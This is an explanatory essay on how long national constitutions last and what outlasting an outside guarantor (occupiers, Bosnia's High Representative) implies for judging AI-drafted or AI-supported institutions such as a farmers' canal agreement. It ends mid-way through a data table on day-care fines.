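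The record comes mainly from the Comparative Constitutions Project. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, set out to list every constitution that any independent state has had since 1789. A document counts if it meets any one of three tests:

- It calls itself the constitution, fundamental law or basic law.
- It declares itself the highest law.
- It sets up or suspends an executive or a legislature.

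About 90% of the documents pass the first test. The researchers left out the United Kingdom.

In these data, a constitution ends when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. A change that follows the constitution's own amendment procedure does not end it, however large the change. South Korea, for example, has overhauled its constitution several times by amendment. The US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because the founders ignored the amendment procedure in the Articles. Replacements usually change more of the text than amendments do. Across 92 features, a constitution after a year of amendments correlates at 0.98 with the text before, while a replacement correlates at 0.53 with its predecessor.

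The 2007 census found 792 constitutional systems, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) puts the number of constitutions written since the American one at more than 900 by 2014. The Comparative Constitutions Project has since extended its chronology through 2025 (*CCP Data*). The *Timeline of Constitutions* on its companion site, Constitute, gives an average life of 25.8 years for constitutions in Europe, 14.4 in the Americas and 12.2 in Africa.

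### Nineteen years, seventeen, sixteen or nine

Estimates of a constitution's typical lifespan vary. The best known is a median of 19 years, from the 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. Their 2007 paper gave a median of 18 years and a mean of 17. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates a half-life, or median lifespan, of 16 years for democratic constitutions alone.

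According to the publisher's page for *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half of all constitutions last more than nine years. A University of Illinois page has the same sentence with "nineteen" in place of "nine". "Nine" is almost certainly a misprint, because half of the constitutions in the 2007 data were still in force after 18 years.

The median gives a base rate if we assume that a constitution's risk of ending is the same every year. If half of all constitutions end within 19 years, the yearly risk *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)^19 = ½, so *h* is about 3.6%. The chance of lasting 50 years is ½^(50/19), or 16%. With a half-life of 16 years, the yearly risk is 4.2% and the chance of lasting 50 years is 11%.

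The mean of 17 years is less useful. At a constant risk of 3.6% a year, the mean would be about 27 years, above the median, because a few constitutions would last a very long time. The reported mean is probably below the median because it counts constitutions still in force only for the years they have lasted so far.

A worldwide median also hides large regional differences. In the 2007 data, constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe and 12.4 in Latin America. Whether newer constitutions last longer also varies by region. Elkins and his co-authors estimated that, other things equal, a constitution adopted since 1945 has a 72% higher risk of ending each year than one adopted before 1919. But in Latin America and the Caribbean, Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found that post-war constitutions lasted longer, with a mean of 30.8 years compared with 17.9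 for earlier ones.

But Jones's mean for the whole region is 15.2 years, lower than the figure for either period. Those figures are therefore probably averages of national averages, which give Haiti's twenty short-lived pre-war constitutions no more weight than Panama's two. Jones also left out Africa, where many of the newest states are.

The best starting point for judging a draft is often the country's own constitutional history. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, about one every five and a half years. An AI's draft for that country should start with much lower odds of lasting than the same text would have in Denmark.

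### Why the risk changes with age

In the 2007 estimates, the risk of death peaked at around ages 10 and 35 and stayed fairly high until almost 50. The book's curve, which *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) compares with the risk of divorce in Norway, is smoother. It peaks at age 15, at about 27 deaths a year per 1,000 constitutions, and falls to about 20 by age 50. Those levels don't fit the median lifespan of 19 years, since a yearly risk that never passed 2.7% would leave about 60% of constitutions alive at that age, so an assessor should use the curve only for its shape.

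A constitution might become safer with age as people get used to it and learn what it requires, or riskier as society changes and its rules no longer fit. For example, 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution covered details of the railways and telegraphs.

The average risk can also fall without any constitution becoming safer. Suppose half of all new constitutions face a risk of 8% a year and the other half 1%, for an average of 4.5%. After 20 years about half survive, much as in the real data, but most of the high-risk ones have failed, so the average risk among the survivors is 2.3%. A draft for a fragile country may therefore never reach the low risk of the old constitutions it imitates.

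### A bargain that the parties can reopen

Elkins and his co-authors treat a constitution as a bargain that its parties may later want to reopen. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman 2014) summarizes their view that whether the bargain lasts depends on whether the parties think they would do better under other terms, what they expect to suffer for breaking it, and how easily they can amend it. The first two conditions also appear in Weingast's game. The third concerns amendment, which gives a dissatisfied party an option besides obeying or rebelling.

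The 2007 paper works this out for a president who finds a limit inconvenient, perhaps because of a war or an economic crisis. The president can accept the limit, change it lawfully by amendment or reinterpretation, or get rid of the constitution. Latin American term limits provide examples of all three:

- Mexico's presidents have kept to the single term in the constitution of 1917.
- Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had the limit amended and ran again.
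- Getúlio Vargas could not run again in 1938 under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

Three design features should make the last course less likely. *Inclusion* means many groups take part in making the constitution and have a stake in it, so more people know the limits it sets and will defend them. *Flexibility* means amendments or court rulings can adjust the constitution. *Specificity* means it covers many topics in detail, which makes breaches easier to recognise.

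To estimate the effects, the researchers followed 185 countries year by year and compared constitutions that ended in a given year with those that did not. They allowed for wars, coups, changes of regime, new constitutions in neighbouring countries, wealth, ethnic diversity and the level of democracy. The last column of this table gives the number by which each feature multiplies the yearly risk that a constitution ends, so a figure below 1 means that constitutions with that feature tend to last longer.

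| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, through amendment | Chance of an amendment in a year, predicted from the procedure | 0.05 (easiest procedure compared with hardest) |
| Flexibility, through courts | Whether any court may review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |
| Specificity | Length in words | 0.26 (longest text compared with shortest) |
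| Inclusion, in drafting | Move toward democracy around the time of adoption | 0.96 for each point on a democracy scale |
| Inclusion, in approval | Referendum or elected convention | 1.41, falling by 9% with each point on the democracy scale |

Ease of amendment has by far the largest effect on how long a constitution lasts. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk were constant over time, the chance of ending in any given year would be about 0.7% for the first and 4% for the second.

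The evidence for inclusion is much weaker. The researchers could not observe who took part in drafting most constitutions, so they used a move toward democracy and occupation by a foreign power as proxies. Public approval was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum means little. Even this difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers warn that their way of filling in missing data makes such marginal results look more certain than they are.

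### The United States and Norway

According to this model, the US Constitution should have died long ago, because a small group of men wrote it in defiance of their instructions, it is not very detailed, and it is extremely hard to amend. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of a book by Elkins and his co-authors, compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. Her long life is not a good reason to take up smoking. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the Constitution's survival to American courts, which have updated its rules by reinterpreting them. They think most countries lack courts that are able and willing to do this.

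They recommend Norway's constitution of 1814 as a better model. Local parishes elected the assembly that adopted it, and 37 of its 112 members were peasants. At 7,424 words, the constitution was longer than all but three of the 37 national constitutions written by then. To amend it, one parliament proposes a change, and after an election, two-thirds of the new parliament must agree. Norwegians have used this procedure for 316 amendments in 67 different years. The amendments turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and gradually extended the vote from property owners and civil servants to all adults.

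Norway fits the theory well, but one long-lived country can't confirm it. The constitution's detail didn't prevent Norway's worst quarrel with the king. The text devoted 19 of its 110 articles to succession and regency, but didn't make clear whether the king could veto a constitutional amendment. The resulting fight ended in 1884, when parliament's side impeached the king's ministers and he gave way. In 1940 the German invaders demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a puppet government, and he refused. Ginsburg and Melton believe the constitution might not have survived if he had agreed. They say their theory describes tendencies, and they give decisions like these much of the credit for the constitution's survival.

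The survival of both constitutions is also evidence against a constant risk. If the risk were 3.6% every year, about one constitution in 1,500 would reach the age of 200, but two of the 37 written between 1789 and 1814 have done so.

### How far to trust the three features

Flexible constitutions last longer partly because of how the data define death. A constitution counts as surviving if a president removes a term limit by amendment, but as dead if the amendment rule is too strict and the president replaces the whole text to get the same result. Easy amendment therefore prevents deaths even when it doesn't protect the limit. Most amendments are small, as the correlation of 0.98 shows, so this can't be the whole explanation. But someone judging whether the two-term rule from the earlier example would hold needs to know how often presidents got around such rules, by whatever means, not how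 long the constitutions lasted.

A constitution can also remain formally in force while people ignore it. Elkins and his co-authors admit that their definition is formal, and that a constitution informally set aside may persist "on life support". Their definition counts the US Constitution as continuously in force since 1789, even though it was not self-enforcing in 1861. They write that Mexico's politics did not match its 1917 constitution until the 1940s, and that real competition between parties came only after amendments in the 1990s.

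*Countries choose their designs*, so easy amendment rules were not assigned at random. Parties that trust each other may agree to an easy amendment rule, write a more detailed constitution and also keep the peace for decades. Ginsburg and Melton treat detail partly as a sign of trust. Their model allows for wealth and past crises but has no measure of trust, so copying the detail from a trusting country may achieve nothing. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extends the model to geography and historical legacies, which may influence both a constitution's design and its lifespan.

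The result on specificity has a further weakness. In 2007 the researchers expected longer constitutions to end sooner, because detailed commitments get in the way of more presidents, but found that they lasted longer. By 2009 specificity was one of the three features in their theory that should help a constitution last. The theory may be right, but they published it after seeing the result in the data. Individual cases are also mixed. Brazil's constitution of 1988 began at 41,404 words and is still in force, while Thailand's, which was about as long, was no longer in force by 2007.

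On inclusion, Klug's *What explains constitutional endurance in Africa?* looks at six countries, including Botswana, Ghana and South Africa, whose constitutions have lasted longer than the global average. Klug argues that the way people made these constitutions can't explain their endurance on its own, and neither can a shared history or legal system.

### Do amendment rules matter at all?

Two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later questioned how much the amendment rule matters. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) compared how well different factors predict the number of amendments. The rules were poor predictors, and constitutions that required larger majorities even had more amendments. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Ginsburg and Melton took this as a measure of "amendment culture", a shared attitude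 about whether amending is desirable.

This matters for endurance because the 2007 study measured flexibility by predicting amendments from the rules. If the rules hardly affect how often a country amends its constitution, the gap between 70% and 13% needs some other explanation.

The political scientist George Tsebelis rejects the cultural account in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* (2025). He points out that most democracies that replaced their constitution kept equally strict amendment rules, so a country that amended often under both texts may have had the same easy rule both times. Tsebelis also simulated data in which the rules did have an effect, and analysed them with Ginsburg and Melton's method. In a run with 100 observations, the method estimated a rule's true effect of 0.8 as 0.1 and exaggerated the influence of the past amendment rate.

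The United States never amended its previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation. If past amendments are the measure of amendment culture, its culture is therefore fossilised, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* puts it. But the Articles went unamended because any one state could veto a change, so the measure is picking up the effect of a rule rather than an attitude.

Tsebelis makes the stronger statistical argument, though his check covers only countries that were democracies in 2013, and Ginsburg and Melton's data cover many more countries. In *Changing the Rules*, the book that contains the chapter, he uses data from over 100 democracies to argue that amendments stay rare and minor only where the rules are strict. Neither side tests whether amending more often makes a constitution last longer. An assessor should treat an easy amendment rule as probably helpful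 and check whether the country's politicians have ever used it.

### Putting the record to work on an AI's draft

Suppose an AI drafts a constitution for a country where half of the past constitutions lasted less than 12 years. If the yearly risk of a constitution ending is constant, a new one has a 31% chance of lasting 20 years. The draft adds a court with the power of review, which earlier constitutions lacked. If adding the court multiplies the yearly risk by 0.57, the chance rises to 52%. An assessor who credits the court with only half of that effect, because stable countries are more likely to set up such courts, gets 42%. These estimates are rough, but they are a check against assuming that a well-written draft will last for a century.

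The assessor should then ask who would do the court's work. If the draft has judges consult a language model to update old clauses, the flexibility depends on the AI and disappears in the removal test. The improvement from 31% to 42% counts only if human judges could reinterpret the text without the model and officials would accept their rulings.

Length should be judged differently when an AI wrote the draft. Friedman explains that detail is a good sign partly because it takes effort to negotiate. Parties who have spent months settling the terms of a clause have shown that they can agree, and they have a reason not to waste that effort. A language model can write 40,000 words in minutes without anyone having to agree on anything. The detail may still make breaches easier to recognise, but it no longer shows that anyone made a deal. For each detailed clause, the assessor can ask which group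 wanted it, who objected, and what the objectors got in return. If nobody knows, the clause doesn't record a bargain, and the draft's length should not count in its favour.

New Hampshire's history suggests that a text can have the inclusion that bargaining produces even if it is written in seconds. According to Friedman, a former colonial assembly produced the state's first constitution in 1776 without asking the people to approve it. That constitution had no procedure for amendment and lasted eight years. To replace it, a convention sent drafts to town meetings across the state. Voters rejected the first by a wide margin in 1779, partly because it looked too much like the old constitution. They rejected another and sent back objections to a third. In response, the convention changed the governor's powers and the system of representation. The version that finally won the necessary two-thirds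 took effect in June 1784 and is still in force.

The drafters of 1781 borrowed heavily from Massachusetts, much as an AI borrows from its training data, and this did no obvious harm. The text became the voters' own because they could reject it and the convention then had to try again. An AI could cut the redrafting from months to an afternoon, but the towns would still need time to debate.

An AI can also make inclusion look greater than it is. It could interview every citizen privately and produce a text that 80% of them find acceptable. But private interviews can't create a focal point, because citizens learn what their neighbours would defend mainly by debating in public and watching each other vote. The assessor should ask whether the groups that could wreck the constitution have argued over the draft with one another, whether they could have rejected it, and whether anything in it changed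 because they objected. The assessor can easily check the last of these by comparing the AI's first version with the final one.

People designed nearly all the national constitutions in these data before AI could help, so the data can't show whether AI drafts do better or worse than others. They are also a poor guide to small institutions such as the canal, which has no president or army. The farmers would learn more by finding out how long earlier water agreements in their valley lasted and what ended them.

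## Learning from cases where an outside power upheld the rules and then left

For some national constitutions, a foreign power has played a role much like an AI's. It wrote the text or ordered someone to write it, enforced it for some years and then left. Such a power is an outside guarantor, which upholds the rules without being a member of the institution. Its departure is a removal test on a whole country, and we can look up what happened next.

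### Constitutions written under occupation

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008), in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, looked for such cases among some 1,600 international disputes since 1816 that had escalated at least as far as occupation. They found 107 occupations of independent states, leaving out colonies, partial occupations such as that of Northern Cyprus, and territories that the United Nations ran, such as East Timor. Most of these countries wrote no constitution during the occupation or in the three years after it, but 26 occupations produced 42 constitutions in all. Russia or the Soviet Union was the main occupier in 14 cases, the United States in nine and France in eight.

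These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. The 13-year figure overstates how long they lasted without outside enforcement, because it includes years when foreign soldiers were still enforcing the text. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, a shorter account of the same research, excludes those years and gives a figure of five. In the data, ten constitutions from an occupation period outlived the occupation, and five of those were gone within two years. The other five lasted 3, 12, 16, 53 and 64 years after the occupation ended. Japan's constitution, the one listed at 53 years, was still in force when the count stopped in 2005.

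An occupied country has often just lost a war, which is a bad start for any constitution, whoever wrote it. Elkins and his co-authors say the pattern changes little when they control for other influences on a constitution's lifespan, but they give no figures. Some of the long-lived cases are also doubtful examples of outside design. Their list links Turkey's 1924 constitution to a French occupation, but Turkish nationalists wrote it after forcing the foreign armies out. Their 1867 entry for Mexico, which lasted 50 years, is the constitution that Mexican liberals wrote in 1857 and restored after defeating the French and the emperor France had installed.

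Occupiers passed on less of their own constitutions than one might expect. The researchers listed 112 topics that constitutions have covered, from the choice of the executive to the national motto, and checked how often two texts agreed in including or omitting a topic. Pairs not linked by an occupation agreed on 70% of topics on average. An occupied country's new text agreed with the occupier's on 75%, and with the country's own previous constitution on 80%. But two texts can cover the same topic and settle it in opposite ways. Japan's constitution agrees with the Meiji constitution of 1889, which it replaced, on 81% of topics, yet the emperor was sovereign under the old text and is only a symbol under the new one.

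A draft can still fail even if it resembles what the country had before. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution collapsed even though it had 80% of topics in common with its Afghan predecessor, almost the same overlap as Japan's had with its own predecessor. It had only 58% in common with the American constitution, the lowest score of any occupied country against its occupier.

Elkins and his co-authors use Weingast's theory to explain why these texts are short-lived. A text that foreigners and a few local leaders write in private makes a poor focal point, because few citizens know its rules or expect others to defend them. While the occupier enforces the text, citizens have little reason to learn to enforce it themselves. Once the occupier leaves, politicians who break a rule they dislike may face no opposition.

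An outside power that promises to come back can also do harm. Cuba's constitution of 1902 included the Platt Amendment, under which the United States would intervene if democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, and each tried to get the Americans to intervene on its side. Farmers who can take every quarrel to an AI judge may likewise stop bargaining with each other.

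### The same questions for three countries

An outsider can supply force, money or judgment (decisions that local parties can't reach among themselves). An assessor should distinguish between these, because an AI mostly supplies judgment. The table also covers which local groups gained from the rules and what happened when the support ended or weakened.

| | Japan (1947 constitution) | Afghanistan (2004) | Bosnia (1995) |
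|---|---|---|---|
| Force | US occupation until 1952, US bases since | US and allied troops until 2021 | NATO troops at first, now an EU force |
| Money | Aid in the early years | About three-quarters of public spending | Heavy aid for reconstruction after the war |
| Judgment | The first draft, but little after 1952 | Settling a disputed election | A High Representative who can impose laws and dismiss officials |
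| Who gained at home | Conservatives kept the emperor, and the left got a ban on armed forces | Politicians and officials in Kabul, but not the Taliban | Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks each got a veto |
| When support ended or weakened | The constitution held | It fell within days | Support continues, but the guarantors are divided |

### Why Japan's constitution outlived the occupation

In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, gave his staff a week to draft a constitution. A Japanese committee had proposed only light revisions to the Meiji constitution, and the press had protested when its draft leaked. The Americans presented their draft in English and expected the Japanese to justify any changes. Nobody has formally amended the constitution since it took effect in 1947.

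The Japanese helped shape the constitution, and Elkins and colleagues call the process collusion more than imposition. The Japanese rejected an article that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land, and they got a parliament with two chambers instead of one. They also put the text into everyday Japanese, replacing the archaic legal style of the Meiji constitution, which few people could follow. This made it easier for citizens to tell when a government broke the rules.

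By one account, Japan's constitution lasted mainly because both sides of Japanese politics stood to lose by scrapping it. Conservatives wanted to protect the emperor, whom some of the Allies held responsible for the war. The left wanted Article 9, which renounces war and armed forces, as a safeguard against a return to militarism. The Liberal Democratic Party governed almost without a break from 1955 and wanted to revise the text, but an amendment needs two-thirds of parliament, and the Socialists kept enough seats to block one. The Socialists were too weak to abolish the monarchy, and a new constitution might have left out Article 9.

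The Japanese public also enforced the rules once without outside help. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Thousands of people protested in the streets and Kishi resigned, although the treaty survived. The United States had no reason to help the protesters, since it wanted the treaty.

This explanation led to a prediction that failed. By 2008 the Socialists had almost disappeared, and Elkins and his co-authors wrote that the balance had broken down and that a revision was likely within a few years. From 2016 to 2019, parties open to revision held two-thirds of both chambers, yet no amendment reached the voters. Something besides the Socialists' veto must be protecting the text, perhaps the referendum that an amendment requires, or disagreement among those who want change. The United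 States has also never entirely left its role as guarantor. Elkins and his co-authors suspect that American military protection has indirectly preserved the constitution. If Japan had had to defend itself alone, it might have dropped Article 9 long ago.

They were also too pessimistic about Iraq, which they contrasted, as a failure, with Japan's success. Iraq's 2005 constitution gave Sunni Arabs little reason to support it, because it postponed dividing the oil wealth until after an election that the Shia were sure to win. Yet the constitution was still in force twenty years later, though American troops had left in 2011 and returned in 2014 to help fight Islamic State. We can use an explanation that fits two countries in hindsight to decide what to check in a new draft, but not to predict how long that draft will last.

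### Afghanistan after the troops and contractors left

Afghanistan's constitution lasted 17 years, from January 2004 until the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. That is the life expectancy of constitutions in general, so in 2020 its age alone would have looked ordinary. But foreigners had supported it the whole time, and the years a constitution lasts under a guarantor can't show how it would do without one.

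According to the World Bank, foreign grants paid for about three-quarters of public spending in the years before the Afghan government collapsed. Without them, the government could have afforded only about a quarter of its spending, which included pay for the soldiers and police who enforced its rules. The army also relied on American air strikes and on foreign contractors who kept its aircraft flying. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the most important cause of the army's collapse was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors. The United States had agreed to the withdrawal with the Taliban in February 2020, and President Joe Biden confirmed it in April 2021.

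The first provincial capital fell on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August. Weingast's theory helps explain the speed. A soldier has reason to keep fighting only while he expects the rest of the army to fight, and everyone had heard the Americans announce that they were leaving. A public date can help people resist a president who overstays a term, but it can also lead a whole army to give up at the same time.

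Outsiders also helped settle political disputes. After Afghanistan's 2014 presidential election, both leading candidates claimed victory. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, brokered a deal that made one of them president and the other "chief executive", a post that the constitution did not mention. The deal may have prevented a war between them, but Afghan politicians had still not shown that they could settle a disputed election by themselves. The Taliban, the group most able to destroy the constitution, had also taken no part in making it.

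### Bosnia, where the guarantor has stayed

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution is an annex to the Dayton peace agreement, which ended the war there in 1995. The agreement divided the country into Republika Srpska, which has a Serb majority, and a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. An international High Representative oversees the settlement. Since 1997 the states that supervise the settlement have let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss elected officials. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed about sixty people in one day.

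In 2026 the guarantors disagreed about who should have this power. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, stepped down under American pressure, according to *US-Diplomat soll in Bosnien Machtvakuum verhindern* (2026), in the Luxembourg newspaper Tageblatt. France, Germany and Britain then rejected the candidate the United States favoured, as Rathfelder reported in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (2026). The supervising states temporarily appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, from 1 July. This was meant to last until 14 July at the latest, according to Mavrak's *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a* (2026). But Crishock was still acting High Representative on 30 October, according to *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026), by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna. Russia argues that the peace agreement provides for no such acting post. The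 EU force also needs yearly approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Crishock's report to the United Nations covers the six months to mid-October. According to Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026), it says that the authorities in Republika Srpska kept ignoring binding rulings of the Constitutional Court, including those on state property, and that blockages slowed the central government and parliament. Crishock warns that this favours a de facto separation of the country. But he also found direct challenges to the constitutional order less pronounced than in early 2025, even though his office had been without a permanent head for months. The text of the report in Slobodna Bosna's *Oglasio se OHR* (2026) describes the general election on 4 October as mostly calm. Crishock has a stake in such findings, because the future of the office he leads depends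 partly on them.

More than thirty years after the war, nobody knows whether Bosnia's rules would hold without the office. The guarantors have a list of conditions for closing it, known as "5+2", and the report found no progress on them in those six months. Anyone who benefits from the office can keep it open by not meeting such conditions. Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, has instead proposed a last High Representative whose only task would be to close the office by a clear deadline (Klix.ba, *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR*, 2026). Nobody can block a deadline in this way, but it may arrive before local institutions are ready, as it did in Afghanistan.

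### Borrowed law that people know how to use

An AI's draft borrows from existing laws even when no foreign power is involved. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) studied when borrowed law works in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. Of the 49 countries in their data, ten developed their legal systems largely at home and 39 took them from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century.

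They call an adopter receptive if it adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or at least made an informed choice between alternatives. A country also counts if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as English settlers in Australia did. By this standard, 11 adopters were receptive and 28 were not. Japan counts as receptive for the codes it adopted in the late nineteenth century, because its drafters worked through French and German models and left room for local custom. Colombia counts as unreceptive because it copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly.

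The researchers combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, including the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption, into an index of how well legal institutions worked. Unreceptive adopters scored about three points lower than the other countries, or 70% of a standard deviation. Receptive adopters did about as well as countries that had developed their own law. Receptiveness mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French or German tradition. The researchers estimate that a receptive adoption would have raised Colombia's income per person in 1994 from $1,400 to about $3,800.

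The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The calculation adjusts for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but only four of the 28 unreceptive adopters were members and only three of the other 21 countries were not. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few countries such as Greece, Chile and Israel. Many of the unreceptive adopters had also been colonies, and colonial rule harmed them in ways unrelated to unfamiliar law. Hong Kong and Singapore are counted as unreceptive, yet both had well-regarded courts.

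Berkowitz and colleagues point out that even "do not steal" leaves open whether it covers overgrazing a common pasture or picking up something its owner seems to have abandoned. People can settle such cases if they know what the rule is for, but may each decide differently if they have only the text. An AI can fit a draft to local custom in seconds without anyone local understanding the result. An assessor can test for that understanding by giving several judges, or members of the farmers' committee, the same ten invented disputes and asking each to decide them alone, without the AI. If their answers differ widely, the rules depend on whoever interprets them.

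### How an AI differs from an army

An occupier has its own soldiers, so it can uphold rules that almost nobody in the country wants. An AI that reads meters or settles disputes needs local people to act on its readings and rulings, so its rules must already have some local support. Losing the AI should therefore usually do less damage than losing an army. This is less true of an AI that directly controls something people need, such as sluice gates or salary payments.

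Occupiers also have their own interests. Haiti's 1918 constitution, adopted under American occupation, made it easier for foreigners to own land. Elkins and his co-authors suggest that occupiers may get more by insisting on a few such provisions than by exporting a whole constitution. An AI's supplier may similarly profit from a clause that requires a certain kind of software. An assessor should check a draft for individual clauses that serve whoever provided it, even if the rest looks local.

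Occupations and AI support differ most in how they end. Occupations are expensive, and governments end them for domestic political reasons, often with months of notice. AI support may be cheap enough to keep for good, or it may stop overnight when a supplier fails. We can learn little about either possibility from the occupation cases. Bosnia comes closest to the first, but because the outside powers have stayed so long, we still don't know whether its institutions could enforce their rules without them.

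### Signs to look for before the support ends

The cases suggest several checks an assessor can make while the guarantor, or the AI, is still in place. These checks come from a few countries whose outcomes the researchers already knew, so they are better at exposing a weak design than at proving that a design is sound.

*A local group would lose from repeal and can block it.* In Japan this group was the left, which had the votes to protect Article 9. On the canal it might be the downstream farms, if changing the quota takes two-thirds of the votes and they hold more than a third.

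*Local people have already enforced a rule against someone powerful, without help.* The Japanese did so in 1960, but Republika Srpska's leaders still ignore the Constitutional Court. The assessor can ask whether the farmers have ever fined the largest farm, and whether it paid. A fine that the AI imposed and collected by itself doesn't count.

Local money should also cover enforcement. An assessor can add up what the guards, clerks and judges cost and compare the total with what members pay in. If an AI supplier provides monitoring free or below cost, the total should include what it would cost to have people do it.

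*The guarantor has to decide less each year.* If the AI settled forty disputes in its first season and six in its fourth, the farmers may have learned to settle the rest themselves. They may also have stopped cheating only because the AI would catch them, so the assessor should find out why the number fell. If it stays at forty, or if the losing side always appeals to the AI before talking to its neighbours, the farmers are behaving more like the Cuban factions.

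Finally, the assessor can separately ask each person who enforces the rules what they would do, and what they think the others would do, on the day the supplier announced it was retiring the model. A clerk who is willing to carry on but expects everyone else to give up will probably give up too.

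## Checking whether the institution will come to depend on the AI

An institution that could manage without its AI today may be unable to in five years. Members forget how to do the AI's jobs, newcomers never learn them, and people who used to need one another no longer do. People may not notice these changes while the AI is running. The assessor therefore has to ask both whether members could run the institution now and how living under it will gradually change them.

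*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) explains how an institution can bring about its own end. Game theorists tend to attribute a breakdown to an outside shock, because in an equilibrium nobody gains by changing course alone. But an institution can itself slowly change some conditions that a model treats as fixed, such as what people know, how rich they are or where they live. Greif and Laitin call these conditions quasi-parameters. The institution reinforces itself if the changes widen the range of circumstances in which people are better off obeying, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

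Behaviour may stay the same for years while conditions change, because people don't notice the changes, have little attention to spare, and expect everyone else to carry on as before. Then, in a crisis, people discover that the old behaviour no longer benefits them, and the change looks sudden.

On the canal, the neighbours' watch would catch 25% of thefts, and the agreement needs slightly more than 19%. Suppose the sensors take over, and the farmers' ability to catch thieves falls by a tenth each season for lack of practice. The watch would still catch enough thefts after two seasons, at 20%, but too few after three, at 18%. The sensors catch 90% throughout, so the theft records look the same in the third season as in the first.

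Members may even support an arrangement more as it weakens. Greif and Laitin give the example of state pensions, which help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. As a result, fewer workers support each pensioner and the scheme pays less, but there are also more old voters to defend it. A survey showing that farmers are delighted with their AI is therefore not evidence that they could manage without it.

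### When help removes the need for neighbours

Many hill farmers in Nepal divert river water into their canals with dams of stones and brush, which floods wash away. The farmers nearest the dam can take water first, but they need the farmers at the far end to help rebuild it. Ostrom and Gardner (1993) studied this kind of unequal relationship in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*. As long as the dam keeps washing away, the farmers at the far end can trade their labour for a share of the water. Permanent headworks, such as a concrete dam paid for by a donor, take away that bargaining power.

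Suppose the water is worth 10 if both groups share it, and rebuilding the dam takes labour worth 1 from each group. Without an agreement there is no dam, and neither group gets anything. If they split the net gain of 8 evenly, each gets 4. Now suppose a donor builds a dam that needs no labour. The head farmers can take all the water they want, which is worth 8 to them, and leave the tail farmers with nothing. Sharing would add 2, and if the groups split that evenly, the head farmers get 9 and the tail farmers get 1. The project has raised the total gain from 8 to 10 but reduced the tail farmers' part of it from 4 to 1, so they will have much less reason to help dig out the channel when it fills with silt.

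Evidence from Nepal fits this account. *Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal*, which draws on four years of research, reports that farmers' own irrigation systems outperform government ones despite the government's advantages in money and engineering. Farmers' systems without modern engineering do especially well. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of a permanent dam, because systems with concrete structures are often also run by the government, and farmers may have built their own canals where the ground was easiest.

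A French case is closer to a removal test, because the outside power did step back. Greif and Laitin recount the political scientist Jonah Levy's study of how the French state took control of the economy, bypassed local business associations and eventually undermined them. When the left wanted local initiative to revive small firms in the 1980s, the state could find no organised local partners. This is one scholar's account of one country, and associations can decline for other reasons.

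An AI that takes over the canal's night watch could have the same effect as the concrete dam, because the upstream farms would no longer need the downstream farms to take their turns on watch. For each job on the AI's list, the assessor should ask who did it before and what they got in return. If the job was all that a weak group had to bargain with, the draft should give that group something else, such as a fixed share of the water that upstream votes can't reduce.

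### When enforcement replaces willingness

People often follow a rule partly out of consideration for others. Penalties can weaken that motive, an effect economists call crowding out. If the penalties then stop, people may behave worse than they did before the penalties began.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with the children of those who came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks. They then had six of the centres, chosen at random, charge 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the counts for each group of centres gives:

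| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First weeks of the fine (5–8) | Rest of the fine (9–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

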